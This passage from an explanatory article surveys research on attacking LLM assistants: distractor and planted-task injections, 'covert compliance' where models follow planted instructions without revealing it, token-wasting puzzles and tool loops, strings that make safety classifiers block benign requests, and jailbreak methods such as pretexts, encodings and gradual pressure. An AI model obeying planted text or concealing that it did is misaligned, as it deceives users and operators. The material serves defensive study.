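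Sentences that caused errors in the cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, also caused errors in stronger models, including R1. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model, which may have made the transfer easier. In Gray Swan's competition, by contrast, injections that beat a weak model almost never worked on the most robust ones.

### Three kinds of clutter

A working assistant reads much more irrelevant material than a single odd sentence. To measure the effect of this material, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, built the benchmark NoisyBench from 11 existing datasets. These datasets test answering from retrieved documents, reasoning, undesirable attitudes such as social bias, and tool use. The researchers ran the same 2,766 examples once without added text and once with each of three kinds of distractor.

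A random document stands in for a wrong page returned by a search tool. A random chat is a conversation about something else, like those that build up when a user does several jobs in one session. The third kind, called a hard negative, is misleading text on the same topic as the question that looks useful but doesn't help.

Misleading text is the hardest to produce, because it mustn't make a different answer correct. For the document tests, Lee and colleagues used misleading passages that came with the datasets. For other tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the question and the right answer and wrote the text. A model then checked that each passage left the right answer unchanged and didn't reveal it, and the researchers discarded the 2.7% that failed. Most of the distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens, or very roughly 9,000 words.

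Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score was 77.8 without distractors, 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with random chats and 48.0 with misleading text. The effect varied greatly between tasks:

| Test, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Clean | Random document | Random chat | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME25) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
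| Questions that need several documents (MultihopRAG) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| Customer service for a shop (TauBench Retail) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

Misleading text hardly affected the mathematics results. An AIME problem contains everything needed to solve it, so the model can ignore the rest of the context. In the document test, as with the invoice assistant, the model has to find its evidence in the context, and the misleading passages look like evidence. But added text can also lower mathematics scores, as when DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from 76.0 to 41.4 on the same AIME problems.

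Lee and colleagues also claim that random text alone makes models misaligned, meaning they show attitudes their developers tried to train out. They cite Gemini's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on the bias test and DeepSeek's from 93.0 to 33.7, but in their results both lower scores come from the misleading text. With random documents, the two models still scored 90.0 and 87.0. Other results support the claim better. With a random chat in the context, Gemini fell from 84.4 to 53.7 on a test of whether a model expresses a wish to survive.

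All seven models in the study date from 2025, so newer models may be more robust. Within one family of Qwen models, larger ones were generally more robust, but the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models had nearly identical results.

### A floor for attackers

Most of this noise, such as poor search results and wandering conversations, isn't hostile. The measured losses still matter for security, because an attacker who can put a document into the context can choose one that does at least as much damage. NoisyBench only adds text that leaves the right answer unchanged, but an attacker could also include a false figure.

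This reasoning applies only to attackers who can get enough text into the context and guess what the user will ask. Someone who edits a public web page may not know what the question will be, but a supplier whose invoices always go to the same assistant knows that the clerk will want the total.

### What a fall of 80.6% means

Lee and colleagues report performance falls of up to 80%. The largest, 80.6%, is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1, when it reads misleading text. It doesn't mean that the model lost 80.6% of its correct answers. The researchers average the 11 scores with the harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals:

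$$H=\frac{n}{\frac{1}{x_1}+\frac{1}{x_2}+\dots+\frac{1}{x_n}}$$

A very low score has a very large reciprocal, so it can dominate the result. These are the small model's scores:

| Test | Clean | 1 / clean | Misleading | 1 / misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealQA | 36.0 | 0.028 | 21.1 | 0.047 |
| MultihopRAG | 73.0 | 0.014 | 26.0 | 0.038 |
| MuSiQue | 60.0 | 0.017 | 8.1 | 0.123 |
| BBEH-Mini | 17.2 | 0.058 | 9.6 | 0.104 |
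| AIME25 | 41.0 | 0.024 | 26.7 | 0.037 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30.0 | 0.033 | 27.4 | 0.036 |
| Self-awareness | 80.3 | 0.012 | 51.0 | 0.020 |
| Survival instinct | 76.5 | 0.013 | 41.0 | 0.024 |
| BBQ | 73.0 | 0.014 | 61.0 | 0.016 |
| TauBench Retail | 10.2 | 0.098 | 0.8 | 1.250 |
| TauBench Airline | 36.0 | 0.028 | 22.0 | 0.045 |
| Sum (before rounding) | 533.2 | 0.339 | 294.7 | 1.743 |

The harmonic means are 11/0.339 = 32.4 and 11/1.743 = 6.3, and the relative drop is

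$$1-\frac{6.3}{32.4}=80.6\%$$

The ordinary (arithmetic) means are 533.2/11 = 48.5 and 294.7/11 = 26.8, which give

$$1-\frac{26.8}{48.5}=44.7\%$$

The shop test accounts for most of the difference. Its fall from 10.2 to 0.8 contributes 1.250 of the 1.743 in the last column, or 72%. Without this test, the harmonic mean would fall by 51%.

The shop test also has an unusually strict scoring rule. A model gets credit for a task only if it succeeds in every one of several attempts, so a moderately unreliable model scores very low. With four independent attempts, for example, a model that succeeds 56% of the time would score about 10%, and one that succeeds 30% of the time would score just under 1%. Many of the other tests give credit if any one of several attempts succeeds. A user who asks once would see a success rate between the scores under these two rules.

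There is a case for the harmonic mean. An agent that can't do one part of its job may be useless however well it does the rest, and an ordinary average would hide that. But it is a poor basis for a statement about how much performance a model lost. For all seven models, the arithmetic mean gives a smaller fall:

| Model, with misleading text | Fall in harmonic mean, as reported | Fall in arithmetic mean of the same scores |
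|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 30.3% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 34.2% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.4% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 40.5% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.9% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80.6% | 44.7% |

The models' ranking hardly changes, so the comparison between them still holds. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average on clean questions under either method but lost a larger share of it than three other models did. The drop is serious by either measure, but for the largest models it is between a fifth and a third, far from the headline figure.

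### Why misleading text does more harm than irrelevant text

Added text may cause errors simply by making the input longer, since models tend to do worse on longer inputs. Lee and colleagues tested this by mixing different kinds of distractor while keeping the total length constant. The mixtures lowered accuracy more than any single kind did, so the content of the distractors must matter as well as their length.

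They also sorted the distractors by how close their meaning was to the question. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning, seemingly because they mistook related text for useful evidence and tried to use it. In another test, the researchers collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. With misleading text in the context, the longer answers were less accurate. Harder questions can't explain this pattern, because the comparison was between answers to the same question. But the pattern doesn't prove that cutting the reasoning short would improve accuracy, since a model may write more because it is already confused.

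Attention weights determine how strongly a model draws on each earlier token. Qwen3-4B gave much more weight to the irrelevant sentences in simple arithmetic problems when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. This is consistent with the model using those sentences to reach its answer, although a model may also attend to a sentence to rule it out.

Lee and colleagues ran the models as agents that could work in several steps and use tools such as a calculator and search. This raised accuracy on questions without distractors, but when distractors were present, the agents did worse than the same models without tools. Wrong conclusions from one step carried into the next, and agents that had misread the context searched again and collected more irrelevant material.

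The order of the context also matters. Losses from random chats were largest when the chat followed the question, because models tended to reply to the last message. Lee and colleagues recommend putting the question at the very end, after any retrieved material.

### Planting a second task

An attacker can also give the model other work to do. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (October 2025), Zhang, Xu and colleagues inserted an unrelated problem into the user's prompt and asked the model to solve it before continuing. The problem could be competition mathematics, programming, a logic puzzle, bracket matching or simple arithmetic. They then used a hidden instruction to tell the model what to do with the original task, such as to give one of two competing answers a higher score.

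In the paper, an attack counts as successful if the model completes the original task without the added text but fails with it. Averaged over models and tasks, accuracy fell by 48.7% when the text came at the start of the prompt, 52.5% in the middle and 60.4% at the end. Some individual results were much worse than these averages, although the paper describes the reduction as "up to 60%". DeepSeek R1's accuracy on general-knowledge questions, for example, fell from 89.2% to below 1%.

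The inserted text contains a command from someone with no authority, so this is partly prompt injection. On the knowledge questions, the hidden instruction told the model always to choose one particular option. A model that obeyed would get almost everything wrong, whether or not the extra problem had distracted it. Zhang and colleagues also tested ordinary injections that contained a command but no problem to solve, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. The table gives accuracy in percent:

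| Model | Knowledge: clean | Knowledge: command only | Knowledge: programming problem | Tool use: clean | Tool use: command only | Tool use: programming problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.0 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 55.3 | 53.4 | 53.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.2 | under 1 | under 1 | 49.8 | 46.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 1.6 | 12.8 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63.2 | 50.4 | 17.1 | 32.9 | 33.8 | 20.2 |

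For DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-8B, the command alone ruined the knowledge answers, so those results mostly measure injection. The tool-use test is better evidence of distraction separate from injection, because the command alone had little effect there, but the programming problem greatly reduced the accuracy of every model except Claude.

A harder problem wasn't necessarily more distracting. Simple arithmetic reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on knowledge questions to below 1%, while competition mathematics left it at 3.5%. Some models may also have run out of space. In a test of following detailed instructions, the small DeepSeek model normally wrote about 2,100 tokens per answer. With a programming problem in the prompt it wrote about 28,700, close to the limit of 32,768, so it may often have stopped before reaching the user's task. (Attackers can also aim at such waste for its own sake.)

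Zhang and colleagues suspected that some training for better reasoning makes models easier to distract. They compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one with additional reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They write that this version did better on clean questions and worse under attack, but in their published results it did worse on clean questions and better under attack. Somebody may have swapped the column headings. Until that is clear, the comparison supports neither conclusion.

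### Following the distractor without saying so

A reasoning model's written reasoning can reveal that it followed planted text, but many products show users only the final answer. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 sort the cases in which a model had followed the planted text. In overt compliance, the model acknowledges the planted instruction. In implicit compliance, it starts on the planted task without appearing to notice anything wrong. In covert compliance, the reasoning shows the model carrying out the planted task, but the final answer gives no sign of it.

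| Model | Implicit | Overt | Covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 19% | 6% | 75% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 44% | 2% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 39% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% | 24% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57% | 13% | 30% |

These percentages are shares of the cases in which the attack had an effect, so they don't show how often it worked. Claude's 30% comes from far fewer failures than DeepSeek R1's 75%.

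"Covert" may suggest more intent than the evidence supports. At least one published attack text told the model not to mention the instruction, so a model that didn't mention it may just have been obeying, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. The result for the user is the same either way. An operator who can read the model's reasoning could check it for signs of another task, but this wouldn't catch a model that mistook last year's credit for a deduction from this year's bill, because that model would be working on the right task throughout.

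### Cleaning up the question

The least invasive defence is to repair the input before the model answers. Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025) do this in two stages in *Robustness of Prompting*. First, they give a language model pairs of damaged and original questions, and it writes an instruction for correcting such damage. A model uses this instruction to rewrite each new question. Second, the software generates another instruction from corrected questions and their answers to guide the model as it solves the problem.

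They tested the method on six sets of arithmetic questions, where accuracy averaged 84.3% before any damage:

| Change to the question | Ordinary prompt | Request to reason step by step | Correction and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or shuffled letters | 77.5% | 80.2% | 82.2% |
| Symbols that look like letters | 76.0% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| Words out of order | 78.4% | 79.9% | 80.2% |
| Words replaced by others that sound the same | 72.2% | 79.0% | 81.7% |
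| Irrelevant facts added | 58.9% | 58.4% | 74.0% |

The method repaired most of the damage from wrong letters, but irrelevant facts still reduced performance by about ten percentage points, and asking the model to reason step by step didn't help with them at all. In one example, a question about two people's ages also mentions the price of a clock and the number of years until its owner plans to replace it. A model can correct a misspelled word without solving the problem, but to remove the clock it has to work out which numbers the answer depends on, which is a large part of the solution. The model can therefore make the same mistake during the correction step that the step is meant to prevent.

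These tests also covered only the five types of damage that the researchers had used to build the correction instructions, so a new type might be harder to repair.

### Prompts and fine-tuning that didn't help

On NoisyBench, better prompts made very little difference. Lee and colleagues tried a prompt designed to help a model find relevant passages in a long context. With random documents, it changed Qwen3-4B's average from 35.7 to 34.8 and Qwen3-30B's from 45.5 to 45.6. The main exception was the small DeepSeek model, whose average with misleading text rose from 6.3 to 14.4. That average is very sensitive to the shop test, where its score rose from 0.8 to 3.5.

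They also tried three systems for context engineering, in which a language model refines the prompt over time or keeps organised notes for later use. The systems brought no marked improvement either, because they removed only part of the noise and sometimes removed information the model needed. The model that refines the prompt or keeps the notes reads the same distractors, so they can mislead it too.

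Supervised fine-tuning usually made performance worse. Lee and colleagues trained three models on examples with distractors and asked them to produce both the answer and the relevant source material. Qwen3-30B's average score with misleading text fell from 41.6 to 27.5. The researchers attribute the decline to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites abilities the model already had.

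### Rewarding the model for finding the right passage

Reinforcement learning worked better. In the basic version, the model receives a reward if its final answer is correct. But a model can reach a correct answer from memory or by luck while attending to the wrong passage, and the reward then reinforces that error.

Lee and colleagues therefore added a rationale-aware reward (RARE). While reasoning, the model must copy or paraphrase the material it identifies as useful into a marked passage. A second model compares this passage with a reference text known to be helpful and gives a reward if they match. The model is thus trained on its choice of material as well as its answer. The share of reasoning that followed distractors fell steadily during training.

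The table gives the harmonic means on NoisyBench. The published average for Qwen3-4B with random documents and RARE is 55.5, but the 11 scores behind it give a different result:

$$\frac{11}{\frac{1}{37.6}+\frac{1}{72.4}+\frac{1}{63.2}+\frac{1}{33.4}+\frac{1}{28.8}+\frac{1}{32.5}+\frac{1}{73.3}+\frac{1}{50.4}+\frac{1}{89.2}+\frac{1}{39.5}+\frac{1}{40.5}}=44.6$$

The arithmetic mean of these scores is 51.0, so a mix-up between the two averages doesn't explain the published number. The table uses 44.6.

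| Model and distractor | Untrained | Fine-tuning | Reward for the answer only | Reward for answer and passage (RARE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, random documents | 35.7 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, misleading text | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, misleading text | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, random documents | 45.5 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, misleading text | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

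With the corrected average, RARE improves Qwen3-4B's result with random documents by 25% instead of the reported 55.4%. The small DeepSeek model's reported improvement of 306% has the same weakness as its fall of 80.6%. The arithmetic mean of its scores rises by 58%, from 26.8 to 42.4. That is still a large gain, but RARE added less than three points on the 30-billion-parameter model.

The untrained Qwen3-4B also scores differently in the two experiments, although Lee and colleagues name the same version of the model for both. With random documents, it averages 45.2 in the main NoisyBench results but 35.7 in the training experiment, and its AIME score is 60.0 in the former but 18.7 in the latter. If 45.2 is the right baseline, RARE didn't improve this model's results with random documents. The two experiments may have used different settings, in which case the comparison within the training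 experiment could still be fair. RARE did better than rewarding the answer alone for every model and every kind of distractor, so the idea looks sound, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Training against planted tasks

Zhang and colleagues had much more success fine-tuning models against their own attack. They inserted distractor tasks into ordinary requests, collected responses from several strong models, and used a judge model to select answers that were correct and undistracted. About 5,100 of these became examples for the fine-tuned models to copy. They also assembled 1,500 pairs of a good answer and a distracted one for preference training, which teaches a model to make the good answer more likely relative to the bad one.

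The table gives accuracy on general-knowledge questions under attack, averaged over three kinds of planted problem. The last column gives accuracy without an attack after both kinds of training.

| Model | Untrained | Preference training only | Fine-tuning only | Both | Both, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% | 4.9% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.7% | 14.4% | 60.7% | 60.6% | 79.7% |
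| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 7.2% | 7.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 30.2% | 30.0% | 38.5% | 39.0% | 65.3% |

Preference training achieved almost nothing by itself and added only a little to fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge questions rose from about 4.5% before training to 57.8% after it. The paper's conclusion wrongly describes this as a rise in the model's AIME score, which would be an improvement in mathematics, but AIME only supplied one of the three kinds of planted problem. The conclusion also slightly understates the improvement, because its starting figure of 4.9% is the score after preference training alone.

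The defence helped less with other tasks. When Qwen3-8B had to follow detailed instructions under attack, training raised its accuracy from 37.1% to 46.8%, compared with 85.6% without an attack. The paper reports a rise to 56.6% on this test for the small DeepSeek model, but that figure is the sum of its three scores (16.5, 18.1 and 22.0). Their average is 18.9%, a gain of about two percentage points.

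Fine-tuning failed on NoisyBench and worked here, probably because the models had different things to learn. Zhang and colleagues trained on the same kinds of planted problem they used in the test, wrapped in similar instructions. A model can learn to recognise such text and skip it. NoisyBench's misleading passages contain no request to solve something else, so the model has to judge from their content whether they are relevant to the question. The supplier's paragraph about last year's credit is a distractor like these, so training a model to skip planted puzzles would probably not help the clerk much.

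## Prompts that waste computation or cause needless refusals

Added text can also make a correct answer slow or expensive, or prevent any answer. Suppose the invoice assistant correctly reports a total of 5,200 euros and flags it, but uses thirty times the usual computation. The clerk may notice a delay, and the operator gets a larger bill.

Reasoning models are especially vulnerable to prompts that waste computation because the amount they write before answering depends on the input. Providers charge for these reasoning tokens as output but often hide them from the user.

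### Puzzles planted in a web page

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (*OverThink*, 2025) planted puzzles in the material that a model retrieves to answer a question. They first looked for puzzles that make models reason for a long time, and found that difficulty for humans did not predict this well. On average across three models, problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took about 8,900 reasoning tokens, while a Sudoku took about 21,100. They suspect that a model reasons longest when it can check each small step, find a mistake and go back. For most tests they used Markov decision process problems, which involve working out the long-run reward from a series of choices. These problems also have many checkable steps.

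A language model then wrote variants of a puzzle, and the researchers kept those that used the most tokens. They also had to get the target model to solve the puzzle without mentioning it. Models tended to ignore a puzzle if the text just told them not to mention it. The planted text therefore gave a plausible reason for solving it and let the solution affect only a minor detail of the answer.

This is indirect prompt injection. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used much the same method to make answers wrong, but Kumar and colleagues wanted the answers to stay correct so that users would have no reason to investigate.

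They tested nine models on 100 FreshQA questions with long Wikipedia articles, 100 SQuAD questions with short passages, and 150 MuSR problems that require reasoning about a story, such as a murder mystery. The table gives average reasoning tokens and accuracy for seven of the models, before and after the attack.

| Model | SQuAD: tokens | SQuAD: accuracy | Murder mysteries: tokens | Murder mysteries: accuracy |
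|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 160 → 7,440 | 100% → 100% | 1,300 → 7,710 | 74% → 72% |
| o3-mini | 140 → 4,900 | 100% → 100% | 650 → 4,920 | 60% → 50% |
| GPT-5 | 150 → 2,940 | 100% → 99% | 1,030 → 5,770 | 80% → 74% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 220 → 4,450 | 100% → 100% | 380 → 710 | 58% → 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 160 → 6,120 | 97% → 97% | 1,180 → 5,680 | 58% → 66% |
| Claude 3.7 | 140 → 2,870 | 97% → 98% | 670 → 1,810 | 80% → 66% |
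| Mistral's reasoning model | 260 → 3,490 | 99% → 98% | 800 → 3,980 | 68% → 60% |

The answers stayed correct on the simple SQuAD questions, but eight of the nine models lost accuracy on the mysteries, where the average loss was between five and six percentage points. The average loss across all models and tests was about two points. The attack is therefore hard to notice on simple questions, but it can reduce accuracy on harder ones.

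### Where the factor of 46 comes from

In their 2026 audit of security benchmarks, Iyer and colleagues cite *OverThink* for a 46-fold increase in tokens. That figure is o1's result on SQuAD, the largest of 45 results (nine models on five tests), and the median increase is sixfold.

The puzzle multiplied o1's token use by 46 on a SQuAD question and by 6 on a murder mystery, mainly because o1 normally writes very little on SQuAD. The number of added tokens differed much less, at about 7,300 and 6,400. Under attack, o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 tokens on all five tests, however many it needed without the attack. The number of added tokens is therefore a better basis for estimating costs than the factor.

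Newer models weren't more resistant to the attack. On FreshQA, o3-mini and GPT-5 both normally used about 560 reasoning tokens, but the attack raised this to 2,180 for o3-mini and 3,610 for GPT-5. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used about 3,900 tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

Kumar and colleagues also planted puzzles in the files that programming agents read. Reasoning tokens increased most when the puzzles were in skills, the instruction packages that users install. OpenCode, running Kimi K2.6, went from 722 reasoning tokens to 9,175. Claude Code went only from 225 to 622, and the researchers consider it more robust. But its output tokens, which also cost money, rose from 2,495 to 10,545, and the researchers note that agents wrote extra files to solve the puzzles. All the agents' programs still passed their tests.

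### What the attack costs

At an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, an answer that takes 500 tokens costs half a cent. If an attack raises that to 23,000 tokens, 46 times as many, the answer costs 23 cents. For 100,000 requests, the bill rises from $500 to $23,000.

That is a pessimistic estimate, because 23,000 tokens is about three times what o1 used in any of the five tests. FreshQA gives a more realistic one, since o1 normally used 570 tokens there and 7,150 under attack. At the same price, 100,000 requests would cost $7,150 instead of $570.

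Both estimates also assume that every request retrieves the attacker's page. In general,

$$extra\ cost = requests \times share\ affected \times extra\ tokens \times price\ per\ token$$

If 1% of the 100,000 requests retrieve the page, the extra cost is 1,000 × 6,580 × $0.00001, or about $66. To do serious financial damage, an attacker therefore needs a page that many requests retrieve, or an attack that adds much more to the cost of each request.

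### Tools that never quite finish

OverThink mostly lengthens the reasoning before a single answer, and the model's output limit caps how much computation that can waste. But an agent produces new output every time it uses a tool, so an attacker who controls a tool can make the agent generate many long outputs.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote the descriptions and replies of ordinary tools. The altered tool reports that the job is still in progress and requires the agent to send a long piece of filler with each further call. It returns the correct result after several calls. An automated search improved the wording, favouring versions that used more computation but still let the agent finish the user's task.

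The tests covered six models and 464 requests from two collections. On one collection, Llama-3.3-70B normally used 260 output tokens per request, but 81,830 under attack. At $10 per million tokens, this raises the cost of a request from about a quarter of a cent to 82 cents. The attack worked and the final answer was still right for 96.2% of requests, close to the 98.1% that the model got right without an attack. Across all models and both collections, the share of requests with a successful attack and a right answer ranged from 76.3% to 96.2%.

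Mistral Large had the largest increase, a factor of 658, from 87 tokens normally to 57,255 under attack on one collection. Seed-32B had the smallest, a factor of about 65, although it used more tokens under attack (85,037).

Zhou and colleagues also measured the effect on other users by running a fixed, harmless workload on the same machine, which ran at about half its normal speed on average. A server keeps working data for each conversation in its graphics processors' memory. The attacked conversations grew to fill between 35% and 74% of the memory set aside for this data, compared with less than 1% normally, so other users' requests had to share what was left.

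These tests ran in a simulator, with one tool per request, so the effect on a commercial service could be quite different. In *OverServe*, Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) tested agents for business software. They increased the number of API requests by up to 93.88 times, at the provider's expense, while the agents still passed the checks on their original tasks. But *Clawdrain* (2026) notes that there is little evidence from deployed agents about resource attacks through third-party skills. None of the six public benchmarks that Iyer and colleagues audited tests for service disruption.

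### Getting someone else's request refused

An attacker can also deny a user an answer by making the safety classifier mistake a legitimate request for a harmful one and block it. A jailbreak depends on the opposite mistake, in which the classifier misses something harmful.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) tested this on the safeguards of the time in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*. They assumed that the user's software adds a stored template to every message, and that the attacker can change it, for example by exploiting a software flaw or tricking the user into installing a malicious template. The user then unknowingly sends the attacker's text along with an ordinary question.

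To find a suitable text, the researchers started with an openly harmful request and changed it gradually. They kept changes that made the classifier more likely to answer "unsafe", but penalised length and similarity in meaning to the original request. The result was a short, nearly meaningless string. Strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, a downloadable classifier from Meta, block more than 97% of users' requests, which included general questions, programming and mathematics. This version of the attack requires access to the classifier's internals, which an attacker has with any downloadable model.

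Llama Guard 3 is an old classifier by now, so the 97% figure is weak evidence about current ones. But the vulnerability remains, since tasks were still left unfinished under PromptGuard in the 2026 tests by He and colleagues. An attacker doesn't need the user's template if the classifier also reads retrieved documents.

Making a filter stricter can make needless refusals easier to cause. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.7. An ordinary question scores 0.1, and an attacker's string raises it to 0.6, so the question gets through. If the operator lowers the limit to 0.5 to catch more jailbreaks, the classifier blocks the question when the same string is added. Raising the limit makes this attack harder but makes jailbreaking easier, because a jailbreaker has to bring a harmful request's score below the limit. Only a classifier that is better at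 telling harmful requests from harmless ones can make both attacks harder.

The usual false refusal rate doesn't measure this weakness, because testers calculate it on unaltered requests. A classifier that wrongly blocks one ordinary request in a thousand might still block nearly all such requests once an attacker adds the right string to them.

### Limits on spending, and who pays for them

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers overloaded services and "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the bill of an operator who pays per use. The risk was last on OWASP's 2025 top 10 list. It is sixth on the 2026 list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

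OWASP recommends limiting input size, which helps against someone who floods a model with text. But OverThink's puzzle added only about 330 tokens to FreshQA prompts that already averaged 7,270.

A limit on output tokens or running time is more useful because it caps the cost of each request. At the price above, a limit of 2,000 tokens means no answer can cost more than 2 cents. But if the model reaches the limit while still working on the planted puzzle, it never gets to the user's question, and Kumar and colleagues warn that users may then pay for an incomplete or empty answer. The limit also cuts off legitimate requests that need a lot of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that limits on tokens and tool calls reduced the cost of their attack but mostly didn't stop it, since the agent used as much as the limit allowed.

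Some models have an effort setting that can make them reason less. On low effort, o1 used 4,940 reasoning tokens under attack, about half of the 10,180 it used on high effort, but still 14 times its normal amount. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the token budget from the user's question alone, so that an outsider's page can't increase it. This should work well for simple factual questions, but it is harder for a request such as "check this contract", where the amount of work depends on the document.

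OWASP also recommends per-user quotas. These work against an attacker who is a customer, as in OverServe. But in OverThink, the expensive requests come from innocent users whose questions lead to the attacker's page. A quota would protect the operator's budget by locking those users out sooner.

Removing irrelevant text before the model reads it deals with the cause, but Kumar and colleagues found that it can also lower accuracy. They had GPT-4o filter the material for MuSR problems, where accuracy was 60% without an attack. When the puzzle was a general-purpose one, filtering left most of the extra reasoning in place and accuracy fell to 0%. When the attacker had woven the puzzle into the story, filtering removed the extra reasoning, but accuracy fell to 30% or 40% (the paper gives both figures). Rewording the material worked better, eliminating the extra reasoning for the general-purpose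 puzzle and reducing it to about 1.5 times the normal amount for the woven-in one, with accuracies of 50% and 40% respectively. The test was probably very small, because accuracy rose from 60% to an unlikely 100% under attack with no defense. Three commercial and open guardrails flagged none of the attacks.

Caching means storing an answer and reusing it when the same question comes up again. If 90% of the affected requests are repeats, the operator pays for the puzzle's extra computation only on the other 10%. But stored answers go out of date, a wrong one reaches many people, and caching does little for an assistant whose every request is about a new document.

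Alarms on unusual spending don't interfere with anyone's work, but they may miss a small attack. In the FreshQA example, an attack on 1% of requests raises a bill of $570 by about 12%, which an operator could mistake for a busy day. The attacked requests are much easier to spot individually, because each uses more than 12 times the normal number of tokens. An operator who records which pages the model read before each expensive answer could find the page those answers have in common and block it.

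OWASP recommends that an overloaded service keep some functions running rather than fail completely, and the same idea can help with provoked refusals. The software can check the user's message and the retrieved documents separately, leave out a passage that sets off the classifier, and answer from the rest. If the passage was on an invoice, the assistant can give the clerk the total and identify the part it left out. The clerk has to check that part because it may include a genuine item.

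## How harmful answers are obtained, and how classifiers block them

Operators accept some needless refusals because the same filters also stop harmful generation. The user who asked the invoice assistant for a convincing fake, supposedly for a course on spotting fraud, wanted something the model would normally refuse to write. Developers try to prevent such output by training the model to refuse and putting classifiers around it in case the training fails.

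### Why refusal training fails

The best-known explanation comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed two causes. They call the first competing objectives. A model learns to predict text, to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and these goals can conflict. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 built on, learned by maximising something like this:

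$$objective = reward-\beta\times drift+\gamma\times prediction$$

Here *reward* is the rating of the model's answer, *drift* is how far the model has moved from its earlier version, and *prediction* is how well it still predicts ordinary text. The constants β and γ set how much drift and prediction matter. Refusing a harmful request raises the reward, but the other terms preserve habits from before the safety training. An attacker therefore looks for a request that those habits make hard to refuse. One method is to get the model to begin its answer agreeably. Each word depends on the words before it, and in ordinary text people rarely agree warmly and then refuse in the next sentence.

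Wei and colleagues tested whether telling GPT-4 how to begin its reply affects how often it answers harmful requests. Out of 32 such requests, it gave harmful answers to 3% when asked directly, 22% when told to open agreeably, and 6% when told to open with a plain greeting. The gap between 22% and 6% is only five requests, but a second test gave a similar result. Instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal produced harmful answers 25% of the time, and the same instructions reversed never did.

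The second cause is mismatched generalization. General training covers a very wide range of text, including rare languages and computer encodings, while safety training covers much less. A model may therefore understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. When the researchers put their requests into a standard encoding, GPT-4 could read them, and 34% of its answers were harmful. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't, and 91% of its answers were unclear and 3% were harmful.

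A more capable model can be easier to attack. Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't remove either cause, and conclude that a safeguard needs to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects, because a filter can't classify a message it can't decode.

Training against particular attacks helped only with those attacks. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, and even refused a harmless request presented as role play. But for each of the 32 harmful requests tested, at least one of 28 attacks worked on Claude v1.3, and the same was true of GPT-4.

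Both models are long out of date, and Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect how either had been trained. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for these failures are not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on the second cause and proposes that techniques that fail separately against a model can succeed when combined, because the combination is unlike anything in its safety training.

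### Pretexts, codes, gradual pressure and computed strings

Most jailbreaks belong to one of a few classes, several of which Kumari describes in *Explained*. One class is the pretext, in which the user gives the model an innocent-sounding reason to answer, such as research, fiction or a professional role. The fraud course is an example. Pretexts mainly exploit competing objectives, since the model has also learned to help teachers and novelists.

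Encoding disguises the request with translation, unusual spelling or a cipher, and relies on mismatched generalization. Gradual pressure spreads the request over a conversation that starts with ordinary questions and moves towards the forbidden subject. Microsoft said one such technique, which it named Crescendo, could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

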